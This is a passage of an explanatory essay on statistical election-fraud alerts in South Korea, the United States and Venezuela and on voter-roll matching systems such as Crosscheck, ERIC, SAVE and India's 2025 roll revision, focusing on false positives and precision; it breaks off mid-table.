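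On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Election Commission and parliament. In a speech nine days later he defended his actions by citing the commission's weak computer security, which he said left election data open to manipulation. He did not rely on a statistical test, so the 2020 paper contributed at most indirectly, by making a suspicion his supporters already held seem more credible. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025. It held that suspicion of rigging did not justify martial law, and noted that the commission had already introduced safeguards, including the hand counts. In May 2025 Yoon attended a screening of a documentary alleging election fraud. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment for insurrection.

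After the recounts, *Fraud Detection Without Specificity* (Kim, 2026) tested Mebane's model by fitting it 228 times to Korean elections from 2002 to 2025 and to artificial elections. Each artificial election had the same spread of turnout and the same spread of vote shares as a real one, but no fraud. The model still classified 5% to 31% of the units in these artificial elections as fraudulent, and in one case reported 8.7 million fraudulent votes.

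Across 58 pairs of real elections and fraud-free copies, the model's estimates had a correlation of 0.98, so the estimates for the copies account for about 96% of the variation in those for the real elections. The largest estimates were for presidential elections between 2002 and 2012, before early voting and the fraud allegations, and they exceeded the estimate for 2020. When Kim reversed the model to look for fraud in favour of the conservatives, it flagged that too. An alert based on the 2020 estimate alone was almost no evidence of fraud. Kim also concludes that raising the model's threshold would not fix it, because a threshold strict enough to clear the fraud-free copies would remove nearly every signal in the real elections.

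### United States, 2020

Many analysts, most of them amateurs, made the statistical claims about Joe Biden's victory over Donald Trump. Trump, his lawyers and his supporters used them in lawsuits, rallies and online videos. Eggers and colleagues looked for the most widespread claims and tested each one.

Some alerts cited a fact that was correct but unremarkable. In 2020, Biden won only one of the 19 counties that had voted for the winner in every presidential election from 1980 to 2016. Most counties voted in 2020 much as they had in 2016, when many of these 19 went heavily for Trump. A model based on the 2016 results alone predicts that Biden would win between one and two of them.

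In a lawsuit, the attorney general of Texas put the chance of an honest Biden victory at one in a quadrillion. Charles Cicchetti, the expert behind the figure, had tested whether Biden's expected vote total in a given state equalled Hillary Clinton's four years earlier. The two were clearly unequal in Arizona, where Biden won 49.4% of 3.33 million votes and Clinton won 44.6% of 2.41 million. When Eggers and colleagues applied the test to state results since 1960, it rejected equality in 1,488 of 1,498 cases. Assuming those elections were honest, the test's false positive rate is about 99%.

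In a video with over a million views, Shiva Ayyadurai also mistook regression to the mean for a sign that machines had switched votes in four Michigan counties. Voters there can tick one box for a whole party or choose candidates one by one. He observed that the more support Trump had in a precinct among voters who ticked one box, the further his support among the other voters fell below that level. This happens because both figures are imperfect measures of Trump's local support, so where one is exceptionally high, the other is usually less so. The same pattern appears in 32 of 35 Alabama counties in 2008, and the same reasoning applied to Biden's votes would lead to the conclusion that Trump had stolen from him.

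In other claims the supposed fact disappeared once the analyst made a fairer comparison. An anonymous analysis claimed that Biden had gained 5.6% too many votes in counties using certain makes of voting machine, including those of the company Dominion. Eggers and colleagues estimated the difference in Biden's share between counties with and without Dominion machines in several ways:

| What the comparison holds constant | Difference in Biden's share, in percentage points |
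|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.7 |
| Clinton's 2016 share | −0.2 |
| Clinton's share, and whether any county in the state used Dominion | −0.9 |
| Clinton's share, and the state itself | −0.6 |

The first two differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The last two favour Trump slightly. The machines were not assigned at random, so even a real difference would not have shown that they changed votes.

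The economist John Lott claimed that turnout was between 1.26% and 2.42% too high in 19 counties where Republicans had alleged fraud, or as many as 289,000 votes. His comparison group included Florida, North Carolina and Ohio, where turnout had risen less everywhere and nobody had alleged fraud. Without those states, the excess falls to about zero. Lott also compared absentee voting on either side of county borders. For a border between two Republican counties, he had to decide arbitrarily which county to subtract from which, and the opposite order reverses his conclusion.

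Trump's lawsuits failed, and officials in Georgia counted all of the roughly five million presidential ballots by hand and confirmed that Biden had won the state, but the dispute continued. In a December 2020 survey, more than 75% of Republican voters saw merit in claims of mass fraud. In January 2026, FBI agents seized the 2020 ballots of Fulton County, Georgia, and the county went to court to get them back. Eggers and colleagues published their paper in November 2021, a year after the vote and ten months after a crowd stormed the Capitol.

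### United States, 2024

After Trump won in 2024, his opponents made similar claims. Three people who had met on Reddit founded the Election Truth Alliance. In its first major alert about Pennsylvania, *Data Analysts Urge for Audit and Investigation of 2024 Pennsylvania Election Results* (2025), the group covered three counties and asked for a hand audit. It gave Trump's margin in the state as 187,382 votes, but the margin was 120,266.

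One of the Alliance's arguments concerns people who voted for a party's presidential candidate but not its Senate candidate. Among mail ballots, this gap was 1.48% for Democrats and 1.96% for Republicans. Among votes cast on election day, it was 0.87% and 4.51%. The Alliance treats the mail figures as normal and the Republicans' election-day figure as suspicious. But voters choose whether to vote by mail or in person, so an honest election would show the same gap if people who came out only for Trump tended to vote in person. The Alliance also found that Trump did best where turnout was high and where more ballots were cast. Turnout-share tests are meant to detect this pattern, but keen supporters can also produce it.

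Mebane then analysed the state as a whole. The Alliance's summary of his working paper, which Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Expert on voter fraud finds evidence of serious fraud in Pennsylvania* (2025) reprinted, gives these estimates:

| Version of the model | Possibly fraudulent votes | Votes attributed to malevolent manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 225,440 | 111,088 |
| With more adjustment for counties | 210,392 | 88,600 |
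| Most conservative | not given | 25,374 |

The figures in the first column exceed Trump's margin, but none in the second do. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *More on election fraud claims in Pennsylvania* gives an interval of about 208,000 to 253,000 for the estimate of 225,440. The estimate of manipulated votes more than quadruples between the most conservative version of the model and the original, so the choice of model matters far more than the uncertainty that the interval measures.

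The blog's first post described the paper's conclusions as disturbing, although the blogger had not read the paper and claimed no knowledge of election forensics. The second post quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who could not understand the paper's analysis. The blogger concluded that an analysis too confusing for Gelman could not support a claim of serious fraud.

Walker and Huseman report that the political scientists Alvarez, Grimmer and their colleague Marc Meredith then ran the model on simulated data containing no fraud, and it estimated about as much fraud as Mebane had found in Pennsylvania. Mebane called this "no surprise", because data without fraud can still resemble strong mobilisation or strategic voting. If so, the Pennsylvania estimate gives no reason to prefer fraud as the explanation. Republicans turned out at higher rates than Democrats in nearly every Pennsylvania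 county, which Meredith considers a simpler explanation than ballot stuffing.

Mebane had acknowledged in his paper, though only on its seventh page, that "maybe most or almost all" of the votes the model classified as manufactured were false positives. He objected that his critics had not seen his whole case, which he is setting out in a book. The book's test cases include elections in France and Mexico where courts or election authorities found serious problems. Those elections cannot be used to measure how often the model flags problems that do not exist, which was the question in Pennsylvania.

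Votebeat's reporters found that Mebane had misinterpreted some of the data, and he revised the number of precincts in the "extreme" class. The original paper singled out Philadelphia and Huntingdon counties for malevolent distortions, but the revision replaced Huntingdon with Bradford without explanation. The version naming Huntingdon was still on his website in September 2026.

*Beyond the Ballot* (Dayaratna, 2024), a survey for the conservative Heritage Foundation, is more favorable to the model, calling it useful because it estimates both the number of fraudulent votes and the probability of fraud. The survey also lists elections in which the model found incremental fraud, including ones in Germany and Canada. Readers who trust those countries' counts may see these findings as false alarms. Kalinin, who worked on the method with Mebane, told Walker and Huseman that it works well in autocracies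 but he was unsure about democracies. He had warned the Alliance that it was looking at "just anomalies".

Pennsylvania had already checked its count against ballots. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Post-Election Audits Confirm Accuracy of 2024 General Election*, every county examined a random sample of 2% of its ballots or 2,000, whichever was fewer, and all reported accurate results. In a separate risk-limiting audit, officials in 32 counties tallied more than 37,000 ballots by hand and found six discrepancies. These audits are good evidence against the Alliance's theory that machines altered the count. However, the risk-limiting audit covered the race for state treasurer, so it would not have caught software that changed only presidential votes. Neither audit could identify a false ballot placed in the box before the count.

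The Alliance sued in November 2025 for a hand count, citing Mebane's findings. A federal judge dismissed the case on 12 June 2026. According to an account by a supporter, greenneighbour, in *The Path Forward*, the judge did not assess the evidence. She ruled that the plaintiffs had not shown a personal injury and that a recount could no longer change a certified result, but she allowed them to file again about future elections. They filed again in August, without mentioning Mebane. Daily Press' *Disputed data, familiar claims* (2026) reports that the Alliance has made similar claims elsewhere, including in Wayne County, Michigan, where officials rejected them.

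### Venezuela, 2024

The dispute over Venezuela's 2024 presidential election began with simple arithmetic. Early on 29 July, the day after the vote, with 80% of the results in, the electoral council announced that President Nicolás Maduro had won. Its figures add up to 10,058,774 votes.

| | Announced votes | Announced share | That share of 10,058,774 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolás Maduro | 5,150,092 | 51.2% | 5,150,092.3 |
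| Edmundo González | 4,445,978 | 44.2% | 4,445,978.1 |
| Other candidates | 462,704 | 4.6% | 462,703.6 |

Every total is the whole number closest to a percentage with one decimal place. Real counts almost never behave like this. With about ten million votes, a tenth of a percentage point is about 10,059 votes, and only one count in that range is closest to the exact percentage. The probability that Maduro's count would be that one is therefore about 1 in 10,059. For González's count to match as well, the probability is about

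1/10,059 × 1/10,059 ≈ 1 in 101 million.

The other candidates' total adds nothing to the calculation, because it is whatever remains after subtracting the first two.

Because people noticed the pattern before anyone calculated its probability, that probability needs correcting for other patterns they might have noticed. Even with a thousand equally improbable patterns to notice, Bonferroni's inequality would limit the chance of finding any of them in an honest count to about 1 in 100,000. The calculation needs no theory of how Venezuelans vote, only the assumption that honest totals are no more likely to end in one set of digits than another.

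The pattern in the announced votes shows almost conclusively that somebody calculated them from the percentages, but not why. Somebody may have invented the percentages and worked out votes to match. Or a clerk may have received only an honest total and honest rounded percentages, and multiplied them to fill in a press statement. Both would produce the same numbers, so the probability of 1 in 101 million doesn't help us choose between them. The council's second announcement, on 2 August, gave Maduro 6,408,844 votes (51.95%) and González 5,326,104 (43.18%). These figures don't have the same pattern, which is compatible with either explanation. Results from individual polling stations could have settled the matter, but the council never published them.

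Venezuela's voting machines print a tally sheet when the polls close, and party witnesses are entitled to a copy. The opposition organised its witnesses to collect these copies and within days published scans from more than 80% of the machines. On these sheets, González had about 67% of the vote and Maduro about 30%, or roughly 7.3 million votes to 3.3 million. The missing sheets could not plausibly have reversed the result. If they were of average size, they held just over two million votes, and Maduro would have lost even if he had won them all.

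Such scans need checking too, and Maduro's government called them forgeries. The Associated Press processed nearly 24,000 of the images, covering 79% of the machines, and counted 6.89 million votes for González and 3.13 million for Maduro. A United Nations expert panel examined a sample and found that the sheets had the security features of originals. The Carter Center, an American organisation that had observed the election, also concluded that González had won. The government did not publish its own copies, which could have exposed a forgery.

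Despite the evidence, González did not become president. Venezuela's supreme court confirmed Maduro's victory in August 2024 without releasing the results by polling station, and González went into exile. Maduro took office again in January 2025 and held power until US forces captured him a year later.

### The choice of comparison

Most of these alerts measured a difference between two groups of voters who would have differed in an honest election too, so the conclusion could be wrong even if the arithmetic was right. The OAS compared late-counted tables with early ones, the Alliance compared in-person votes with mail votes, and Cicchetti compared one year with another. Lott's is the starkest case, because his result depended on which states he included and on the order of subtraction. An analyst who wants to find fraud and is free to make such choices will usually find a difference that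 seems to show it.

No comparison is neutral, but some are better than others. Kim's fraud-free copies and the rerun of Cicchetti's test on sixty years of elections both measure how often the method raises an alarm when there is no reason for one. An analyst can run such a check before publishing, and doing so would have stopped several of these alerts. In Venezuela the comparison was with a rule of arithmetic, so no political trend could explain the match. That made the anomaly much better established than the others, though it still could not show whether the match came from forgery or clerical work.

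None of the alerts established fraud by statistics alone, but statistical analysis was enough to refute some of the arguments for it. It showed that Cicchetti's test flags almost every election and that the jump at 95% of the count in Bolivia came from faulty analysis. South Korea's recounts and Georgia's hand count went further by checking the totals against paper ballots, as prosecutors in Poland did in 2025.

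A North Carolina case suggests how a statistical alert can contribute to a sound decision. In the state's ninth congressional district in 2018, a political scientist measured the gap between the Republican candidate's share of mail ballots and his share on election day, then compared it with the gap in other counties, elections and states. Bladen County stood out in each comparison, as Dayaratna recounts. The elections board heard this analysis as evidence, along with details of how Republican operatives had handled absentee ballots, and ordered a new election. The statistics narrowed the problem to one county and one kind of ballot, which was specific enough for investigators to question the people involved.

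Checks were slow in most of the other disputes. The OAS issued its warning one day after the vote, but Idrobo and colleagues didn't circulate their rebuttal until Morales had been out of office for seven months. Min's recount took place 14 months after the Korean election, and the ruling came 13 months later. In Venezuela, the stronger evidence appeared within days because the opposition had prepared to collect tally sheets before anyone voted.

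## Voter-roll matching in the United States

Election officials use roll matching to look for ineligible and double voters, who leave hardly any trace in vote totals. In most of the disputes described above, outsiders raised the alert and could only ask for an investigation, but an official who flags a voter can suspend or cancel the registration.

Election officials need a way to find outdated registrations. About 10% of Americans move home each year, often without telling their election office, and up to one registration in eight may be out of date, according to *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors* (Huber, Meredith and colleagues, 2021). *Cross-State Strategic Voting* (Dahl, Engelberg and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 3% of US voters are registered in two states. The second registration is usually left over from a move, and voters commit a crime only if they vote with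 both.

### How matching goes wrong

American voter lists have no common identifying number, so software has to compare names, birth dates, addresses and sometimes the last four digits of a Social Security number. It can wrongly link two people who share these details, or fail to link two records of the same person because of a typing mistake or a variant spelling. Even when the link is correct, one of the records may be years out of date.

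Loose matching puts eligible voters at risk when a match counts against them, as in a search for duplicate registrations, while strict matching puts them at risk when they need a match to register. *(Almost) all of entity resolution*, a review of record-linkage methods, describes Georgia's "exact match" law, under which a typing error or a different spelling of a name could put a registration on hold.

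Shared names and birthdays produce more false links than most people expect. Suppose 200 people named Michael Johnson, all born in 1970, vote in an election. They form 200 × 199 ÷ 2 = 19,900 pairs. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, each pair has a 1 in 365 chance of sharing one, so about 55 pairs will match on name and full date of birth even if nobody voted twice. A state with only 20 of these men would expect about half a pair. Matching across the whole country is much riskier than matching within one state because ten times as many people produce about a hundred times as many coincidences.

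Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020), in *One Person, One Vote*, turned this arithmetic into an estimate of double voting in the 2012 presidential election. For each combination of name and birth year, they counted the pairs of votes with the same birthday and subtracted the number expected by chance:

double voters ≈ [m − ½n(n − 1) × Σp²] ÷ (1 − Σp²).

Here n is the number of votes cast under that name and birth year, m is the number of pairs with matching birthdays, and Σp² is the chance that two such people share a birthday. If 60 pairs of Michael Johnsons matched instead of the expected 55, the formula would give about 5.5 double voters. The number of matches varies by chance by about seven in either direction, so the estimate for one name is unreliable, but the errors largely cancel when the estimates for all names are added. The method does not identify which of the 60 pairs are double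 voters.

Birthdays are not spread evenly. Fewer births fall on weekends, and many women called June were born in June. This makes it more common for two voters to share a name and birth date by chance, and accounting for it lowered the estimate of double votes by about a quarter. An earlier method also ignored changes in the popularity of names over time, and on the same records it would have produced an estimate of about 200,000 double votes, roughly ten times as many.

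Goel and colleagues found 763,133 pairs with the same first name, last name and date of birth among the 104 million vote records they considered reliable enough to use. They estimate that about 21,700 of these pairs were double votes, so treating every match as a double vote would be wrong 97% of the time. Scaled up to the whole electorate, their estimate implies that about one voter in 4,000 voted twice.

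Even that rate may be too high, because clerks sometimes record a vote under the wrong name. Charles Jeter, a North Carolina legislator, appeared to have voted in two states in 2004 because his mother had signed the South Carolina poll book next to his old registration instead of her own. Such errors in 1.3% of registrations would explain nearly all the apparent double votes. In an audit of 47 Philadelphia precincts, 1% of the people with no vote in the poll book had one in the electronic file. At that error rate, the national estimate falls to about one in 13,000.

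Birth dates contain errors too. The 2012 file lists 14% of voters as born on the first of a month, compared with the roughly 3% that would be normal. Some offices enter the first when they do not know the date. Goel and colleagues left these records out, but a matching program that keeps them will wrongly match many records that belong to different people.

### Crosscheck

The Interstate Crosscheck Program was a group of states that pooled their voter lists and flagged any registration with the same first name, last name and date of birth as one in another member state. In 2012 it processed more than 45 million registrations and flagged over a million. Goel and colleagues obtained the 100,140 pairs it had sent to Iowa. For 34,900 of these pairs, they could tell whether the last four digits of the two Social Security numbers matched. Two different people with the same name and date of birth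 have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing those digits, so a match almost always means that both registrations belong to the same person.

| Which registrations had a vote in 2012 | Same digits (one person) | Different digits (two people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the earlier registration | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only the later one, or date unknown | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Neither | 14,008 | 3,178 |
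| Total | 25,987 | 8,913 |

Crosscheck's precision was about 74% for detecting duplicate registrations but about 0.02% for detecting double voting (seven of 34,900 pairs).

Indiana instructed its local officials to cancel the older registration in a matched pair. Among the Iowa pairs that did belong to one person, that rule would have impeded 2,542 legitimate votes and stopped seven double votes, a ratio of more than 300 to one. In the 2014 data, the ratio was about 220 to one. These matches were correct, but it was a mistake to assume that the older registration was no longer in use. A voter who moves to another state and then returns may use the first registration again. States also differ in whether they record the date when a person first registered or the date of the latest change.

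The ratio is worse if officials cannot exclude pairs made up of two different people. This can happen when a Social Security number is missing, and at least one was missing in 65% of Iowa's pairs. Indiana's rule, applied to all 34,900 pairs in the table, would have impeded up to 5,696 legitimate votes, about 800 for each double vote stopped.

These pairs were not a random sample, and double voting may have been unusually rare among them. But even if it were ten times as common, about 36 legitimate votes would be impeded for each double vote prevented. Not every impeded vote was necessarily lost, because some of the affected voters could have registered again in time. A federal appeals court ruled against Indiana's policy in 2019, and Crosscheck was defunct by 2021.

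### Wisconsin's list of suspected movers

Many states now use the Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC), a nonprofit governed by its member states. It compares their voter lists with each other, with driver records and with the postal service's change-of-address records. In October 2017 it told Wisconsin that 341,855 voters might have moved. The state sent each of them a postcard, and 6,153 replied that they still lived at the same address. Wisconsin took the other 335,702 off the rolls.

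Some suspected movers in Wisconsin turned up to vote in February 2018. The state then restored 12,133 registrations because it doubted the data. It gave polling stations separate lists of the remaining suspected movers, who could still vote if they signed to confirm their address. ERIC's rules keep its flags confidential, but Wisconsin's poll books are public, so Huber and colleagues could count the people who had voted from an address they had supposedly left.

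An estimated 4% or more of the people on Wisconsin's lists of suspected movers voted at their registered address in 2018. The true error rate is higher, because the method misses people who had not moved but did not vote. Among suspected movers who voted somewhere in Wisconsin, about 9% voted at their registered address. Together, the postcard replies, the restored registrations and these voters show about 28,000 apparent errors, or 8% of the original flags, of which the postcards had identified barely a fifth.

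The error rate was higher for minority voters than for white voters. Huber and colleagues inferred each voter's probable race and found that 2.7% of white suspected movers had voted at the address in question, compared with 6.5% of minority ones. Higher minority turnout did not explain the difference, since among suspected movers who voted, the error rate was about 10% for white voters and more than 21% for Black voters. The gap shrank by about a third when the researchers compared voters within the same municipality.

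Complicated apartment addresses did not explain the difference, although the researchers had expected them to. A more likely cause is that minority voters move more often, which makes it harder to tell which address is the latest. Other people were flagged because they had registered a car at a business, a holiday home or a child's college address.

Huber and colleagues still did not recommend abandoning ERIC, since most of its flags were correct. Wisconsin's next list, in 2019, named 232,579 people, and about 7% of them said they had not moved, according to WPR, the state's public radio network. Fewer than 2% had said so in 2017, so either the list had become less accurate or more people had responded. Some states also treat not voting as a sign that a person may have moved. Swift and Loving studied changes to 35.5 million registrations and found that requiring this practice led to less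 accurate identification of movers.

### SAVE and its data

The largest matching exercise now under way checks citizenship using Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a system run by US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Until 2025, SAVE was mainly used to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. States could also use it to check voters, but only one at a time, for a fee, and with an immigration number that registration forms do not ask for.

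In March 2025 President Trump ordered the department to give states free access to federal citizenship data. USCIS connected SAVE to Social Security records and later to passport records, and states can now upload entire voter lists. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune reported that, according to a USCIS official, the agency had tested and deployed the new version in two weeks.

A SAVE search starts with Social Security records and moves on to other databases if those don't show that the person is a citizen. Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they naturalise, and the Social Security Administration has relied on them to report the change. Homeland Security's own records are more accurate, but in early 2026 staff still needed an immigration number to search some of them. SAVE also has trouble with people who became citizens automatically as children when their parents naturalised.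 NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* describes one of them, Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and has a US passport. Denton County, Texas, cancelled his registration after he missed a 30-day deadline to prove his citizenship.

By May 2026 states had run at least 67 million registrations through SAVE, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration promotes program to check voter eligibility*. The first 60 million checks flagged about 24,000 people as potential noncitizens, or 0.04%, and about 350,000 as apparently dead. Texas checked more than 18 million voters and flagged 2,724 as potential noncitizens, about 0.015%.

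### What happened to the flags

Some counties have followed up the people on their lists:

| County | Flagged | What officials found |
|---|---|---|
| Denton, Texas | 84 | 12 proved citizenship; 14 had stated on their forms that they were not citizens; 58 unresolved |
| Travis, Texas | 97 | 11 had proof of citizenship on file with the state; a later count gives 65 |
| Moore, Texas | 11 | 6 were citizens |
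| Boone, Missouri | 74 | 41 came off the list after federal corrections |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 came off the list after federal corrections |
| Charlotte, Florida | 15 | 2 had already documented their citizenship |
| Polk, Florida | not known | 69 were confirmed noncitizens |
| Alachua, Florida | not known | 9 removed as noncitizens |

The unresolved cases make precision hard to calculate. In Denton County, 14% of the flagged voters proved that they were citizens. If everyone who did not reply was also a citizen, the share would be 83%. ProPublica and the Tribune found that more than 5% of the flagged voters were citizens across the 97 Texas counties that had checked state records or written to voters. This figure is also a minimum. The Texas Tribune reported in December 2025 that 11 flagged voters in Travis County had proof of citizenship on file at the state's Department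 of Public Safety. The Washington Times (2026) reports the county's own later figure of 65.

Missouri checked only about 6,000 voters it already had some reason to suspect. It then told county clerks to temporarily block the flagged voters from voting while it verified the results. In Boone County, the second person on the list had registered at his own naturalisation ceremony, with help from the clerk's staff. Revised lists followed in January 2026, after USCIS gained access to passport data. The original errors therefore arose partly because the searches started before the data were ready, and later searches should be more accurate.

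SAVE also finds people who should not be on the rolls, according to the Florida figures reported by the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Putterman, 2026). Three of the nine people removed in Alachua County had voted within the past four years. Polk County had 69 confirmed cases but could not say how many people SAVE had flagged there in total, so SAVE's precision in that county cannot be calculated.

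A person correctly flagged as a noncitizen may not have committed fraud. Election workers had registered the 14 noncitizens in Denton County by mistake, even though they had told the truth on their forms, and none had voted. In Minnesota, federal agents subpoenaed records on about 130 people and referred one for prosecution, according to *Inside Trump's Failed Hunt For Noncitizen Voters* (Fifield, 2026).

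In Utah's review, SAVE cleared most of the voters whose citizenship was in doubt, but state staff later cleared most of the people SAVE had failed to clear. *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters*, published by FactCheck.org, reports that driver's licence data left the citizenship of 71,314 voters unclear. SAVE reduced that number to 8,836, sparing officials about 62,500 investigations. State staff then cleared more than 94% of the remainder, leaving 486. Letters to the 486 brought 52 replies, and by January 2026 the state had confirmed one noncitizen.

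Friedman and Orey (2026) report in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* that a further Utah audit found 27 noncitizens and another 25 likely noncitizens among more than two million records. The first review had evidently missed some cases or left them unresolved. Nobody has measured SAVE's detection rate, which would require checking a sample of the voters it cleared.

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, made the widest comparison so far, using detailed data from four jurisdictions. It found that 22% of the people flagged were citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026). Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, describes this as SAVE misidentifying at least one in five American voters. That wording is easy to misread, because the figure is a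 share of flagged voters, not of all voters. Precision is therefore at most 78%. If the same share applied in Texas, about 600 citizens would have been wrongly flagged, or roughly one in 30,000 voters. The false positive rate can be that low while a fifth of the flags are wrong because so few noncitizens are on the rolls. That rate is an average, and the risk is much higher for naturalised citizens than for people born in the United States.

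### The 98% accuracy figure

USCIS reported to Congress that SAVE's accuracy was 98% in 2025, down from 99% in 2024, and lowered its target from 99% to 97%. The Washington Times explains that the figure measures how often agency staff verified records correctly in manual reviews. It does not measure the share of flagged voters who are noncitizens or the accuracy of the automated search.

As in the earlier example of polling stations, a check can have high accuracy but low precision. Suppose staff review 980 citizens and 20 noncitizens. They identify all 20 noncitizens but also label 20 citizens as noncitizens. They classify 980 of the 1,000 people correctly, an accuracy of 98%, but half of the 40 people they label as noncitizens are citizens.

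It is also unclear how many flagged voters get a manual review. USCIS told PolitiFact that staff check for inconsistencies before returning a flag on someone who claims to be a citizen. But states use searches by Social Security number to check their voter rolls. According to a privacy assessment that Homeland Security published in October 2025, quoted by NPR, those searches do not allow the second and third steps of review.

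### The dispute over its use

The government mainly argues that SAVE supplies leads and the states decide what to do with them. Brian Broderick, who heads the USCIS division responsible for SAVE, said that when the system cannot verify someone's citizenship, the state decides whether that person belongs on the roll. States had long wanted better federal data, because most people register by swearing that they are citizens, without having to show proof. Scott Schwab, the Republican secretary of state of Kansas, had doubted that noncitizens were a significant fraud threat, but he now calls SAVE one of the most important tools states have. Ohio's secretary of state, Frank LaRose, argues that voters' rights are safe because anyone wrongly removed can restore their registration by showing proof of citizenship.

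Critics reply that some states treat a flag as proof that a voter is not a citizen. Texas had agreed with USCIS to verify matches further, but it sent the names to counties without first checking its own driver's licence records. Many counties only sent a letter, which Nel took for junk mail. In one survey, 7% of adult citizens in Texas said they lacked easy access to documents proving citizenship. Flagged people may also face a criminal investigation, and an official in Cameron County described a citizen who was afraid to bring documents to a county building in case federal officers were there. *Watch Out for False Voter Fraud Claims Fueled by SAVE Program* (Singh, 2026) warns that misuse of the system could disenfranchise Americans and erode trust in elections.

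The critics are more convincing about cancelling registrations after a single letter, because silence is weak evidence that a flag was right, as Wisconsin's unanswered postcards had shown. The government's case is stronger when officials use SAVE as Utah did, to shorten a list that staff then investigate, but this depends on careful staff work. A letter from Senator Padilla's office (2026) reports a whistleblower's allegation that USCIS told employees to investigate 40 suspected unlawful voters a day, about 12 minutes each, using data of doubtful origin.

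In May 2026 Texas finally asked its Department of Public Safety to check all 2,724 names. In August the state elections director told counties to reinstate voters who had already given the department proof of citizenship, according to The Texas Tribune. She said most of SAVE's data agreed with the department's. She could not say how many voters the instruction affected, and there was no official count of citizens whose registrations counties had cancelled.

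A federal judge had already blocked the overhauled system in June, ruling that it violated privacy and voting rights. In July another judge ordered Homeland Security to restore access for Florida, Ohio, Iowa and Indiana under an earlier settlement. The Supreme Court allowed use of the system again in September (NPR, *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks*, 2026). Richer expected this to have little effect on how elections are run and perhaps to improve the quality of the rolls slightly (*Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It’s Not as Big a Deal*, 2026). Five weeks before the November midterms, the search for noncitizens had not led to purges large enough to affect the elections, according to News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026).

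In findings published a month after the midterms, the Bipartisan Policy Center concluded that SAVE performs poorly as the "sole arbiter" of citizenship but is valuable as an initial screen. The county results support both conclusions. A state that followed them would not cancel a registration until someone had confirmed the flag from another record.

### Signature checks on mail ballots

Some election offices also use matching software to compare the signature on a mail ballot's envelope with one on file and score their similarity. If the score is above a threshold the office has chosen, the ballot can go forward. Otherwise, staff usually examine the signature themselves. People's signatures vary from day to day and change over the years, so a low score has many innocent causes.

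Much less is known about the error rates of signature-verification software than about those of roll matching. The share of ballots an office rejects does not measure these errors, because officials seldom learn who signed a rejected envelope. Forgery is probably rare, so even with a low false positive rate, most of the signatures the software flags could be genuine. An office could measure its error rates by contacting a random sample of voters, including some whose ballots the software accepted, and asking whether they had signed their envelopes.

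## India's 2025–2026 roll revision

SAVE flagged about 0.04% of the first 60 million registrations it checked. Matching software that India's Election Commission ran on its rolls in late 2025 flagged 17% of voters in West Bengal and 41% in Madhya Pradesh. Officials in West Bengal summoned flagged voters to hearings a few months before a state election, and more than two million people lost their registrations.

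The software was part of the Special Intensive Revision, a re-registration of voters that the Commission announced in June 2025. The revision began in Bihar and then moved to 12 other states and territories.

### Matching voters to a twenty-year-old roll

After Bihar, the Commission introduced "mapping", which let voters stay registered without showing documents if they could point to their own entry, or a relative's, on a roll from 2002–2004. Anyone who couldn't was "unmapped" and had to produce one of 13 documents. The chief election commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, presented mapping as a relief for citizens, and it did spare most of them from showing documents. West Bengal's draft roll of 16 December 2025 had only about 3.2 million unmapped voters.

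Shortly before the draft rolls came out, the Commission activated software that also checked the mapped voters. According to The Reporters' Collective, an Indian investigative outlet that obtained some of the Commission's internal records, the software reported a "logical discrepancy" if:

- more than six voters had linked themselves to the same person on the old roll;
- a parent was less than 15 or more than 45 years older than the voter;
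- a grandparent was less than 40 years older;
- the name of the relative did not match the entry on the old roll; or
- the voter's gender did not fit the voter's name.

Constituency officials received the flags and printed the resulting notices through ERONET, the Commission's software for managing the rolls.

Ordinary families can break each of these rules. Anyone under about 41 was too young for West Bengal's 2002 roll and had to cite an older relative. If seven siblings all cite their father, the software flags all seven. It also flags the child of a woman who gave birth at 14 or of a man who became a father at 46. If a woman and her daughter each give birth at 19, both births satisfy the parent rule, and both women could have married at 18, the legal minimum. But the software flags the grandchild for citing a grandmother who is only 38 years older. Errors in recorded ages can also trigger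 flags. If the old roll makes a mother three years too young, a true gap of 17 years becomes 14.

Names are harder still, because most of West Bengal's 2002 records were in Bengali. The Commission digitised them, used software to convert the names into English letters and compared the results with the spellings voters use now. A later investigation by The Reporters' Collective found that this produced mismatches between "Mohammed" and its usual abbreviation "Md", or between "Chattopadhyay" and "Chatterjee", two forms of one surname. Krishnan's *Logical discrepancy but illogical interim orders?* reports that Kalyan Banerjee, a member of parliament, told the Supreme Court that his son had come under suspicion because "Banerjee" is the anglicised form of "Bandopadhyay".

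Nobody had properly tested the digitised rolls. A senior state-level official said he did not know whether they were 95% or 60% accurate. If the software required exact matches and the conversion garbled 17% of names, those errors alone would produce as many flags as West Bengal had in mid-December. On 29 December, two days after the first summonses went out, the state's election office acknowledged "sporadic errors" in the conversion.

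Changed constituency boundaries may have caused further mismatches. The Wire reports that Md Nehal Uddin Anwer, an accountant in Kolkata, received a notice that his father's name did not match the 2002 roll. He brought his father's serial number from that roll to his hearing but still lost his registration. West Bengal redrew and renumbered its constituencies in 2008, and the 2002 roll lists his father under an old constituency. The Wire suspects that the matching method produced the mismatch, but no tribunal has yet ruled on his appeal.

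The Commission had reason to expect the new checks to flag some voters wrongly. During the Bihar revision, it told the Supreme Court that its software for finding duplicate voters had varied in accuracy and that many suspected duplicates were not duplicates. The Commission dropped that software in Bihar but relied on the new checks within months.

### From flags to exclusions

The West Bengal figures come from several stages of the process:

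| Stage | Number |
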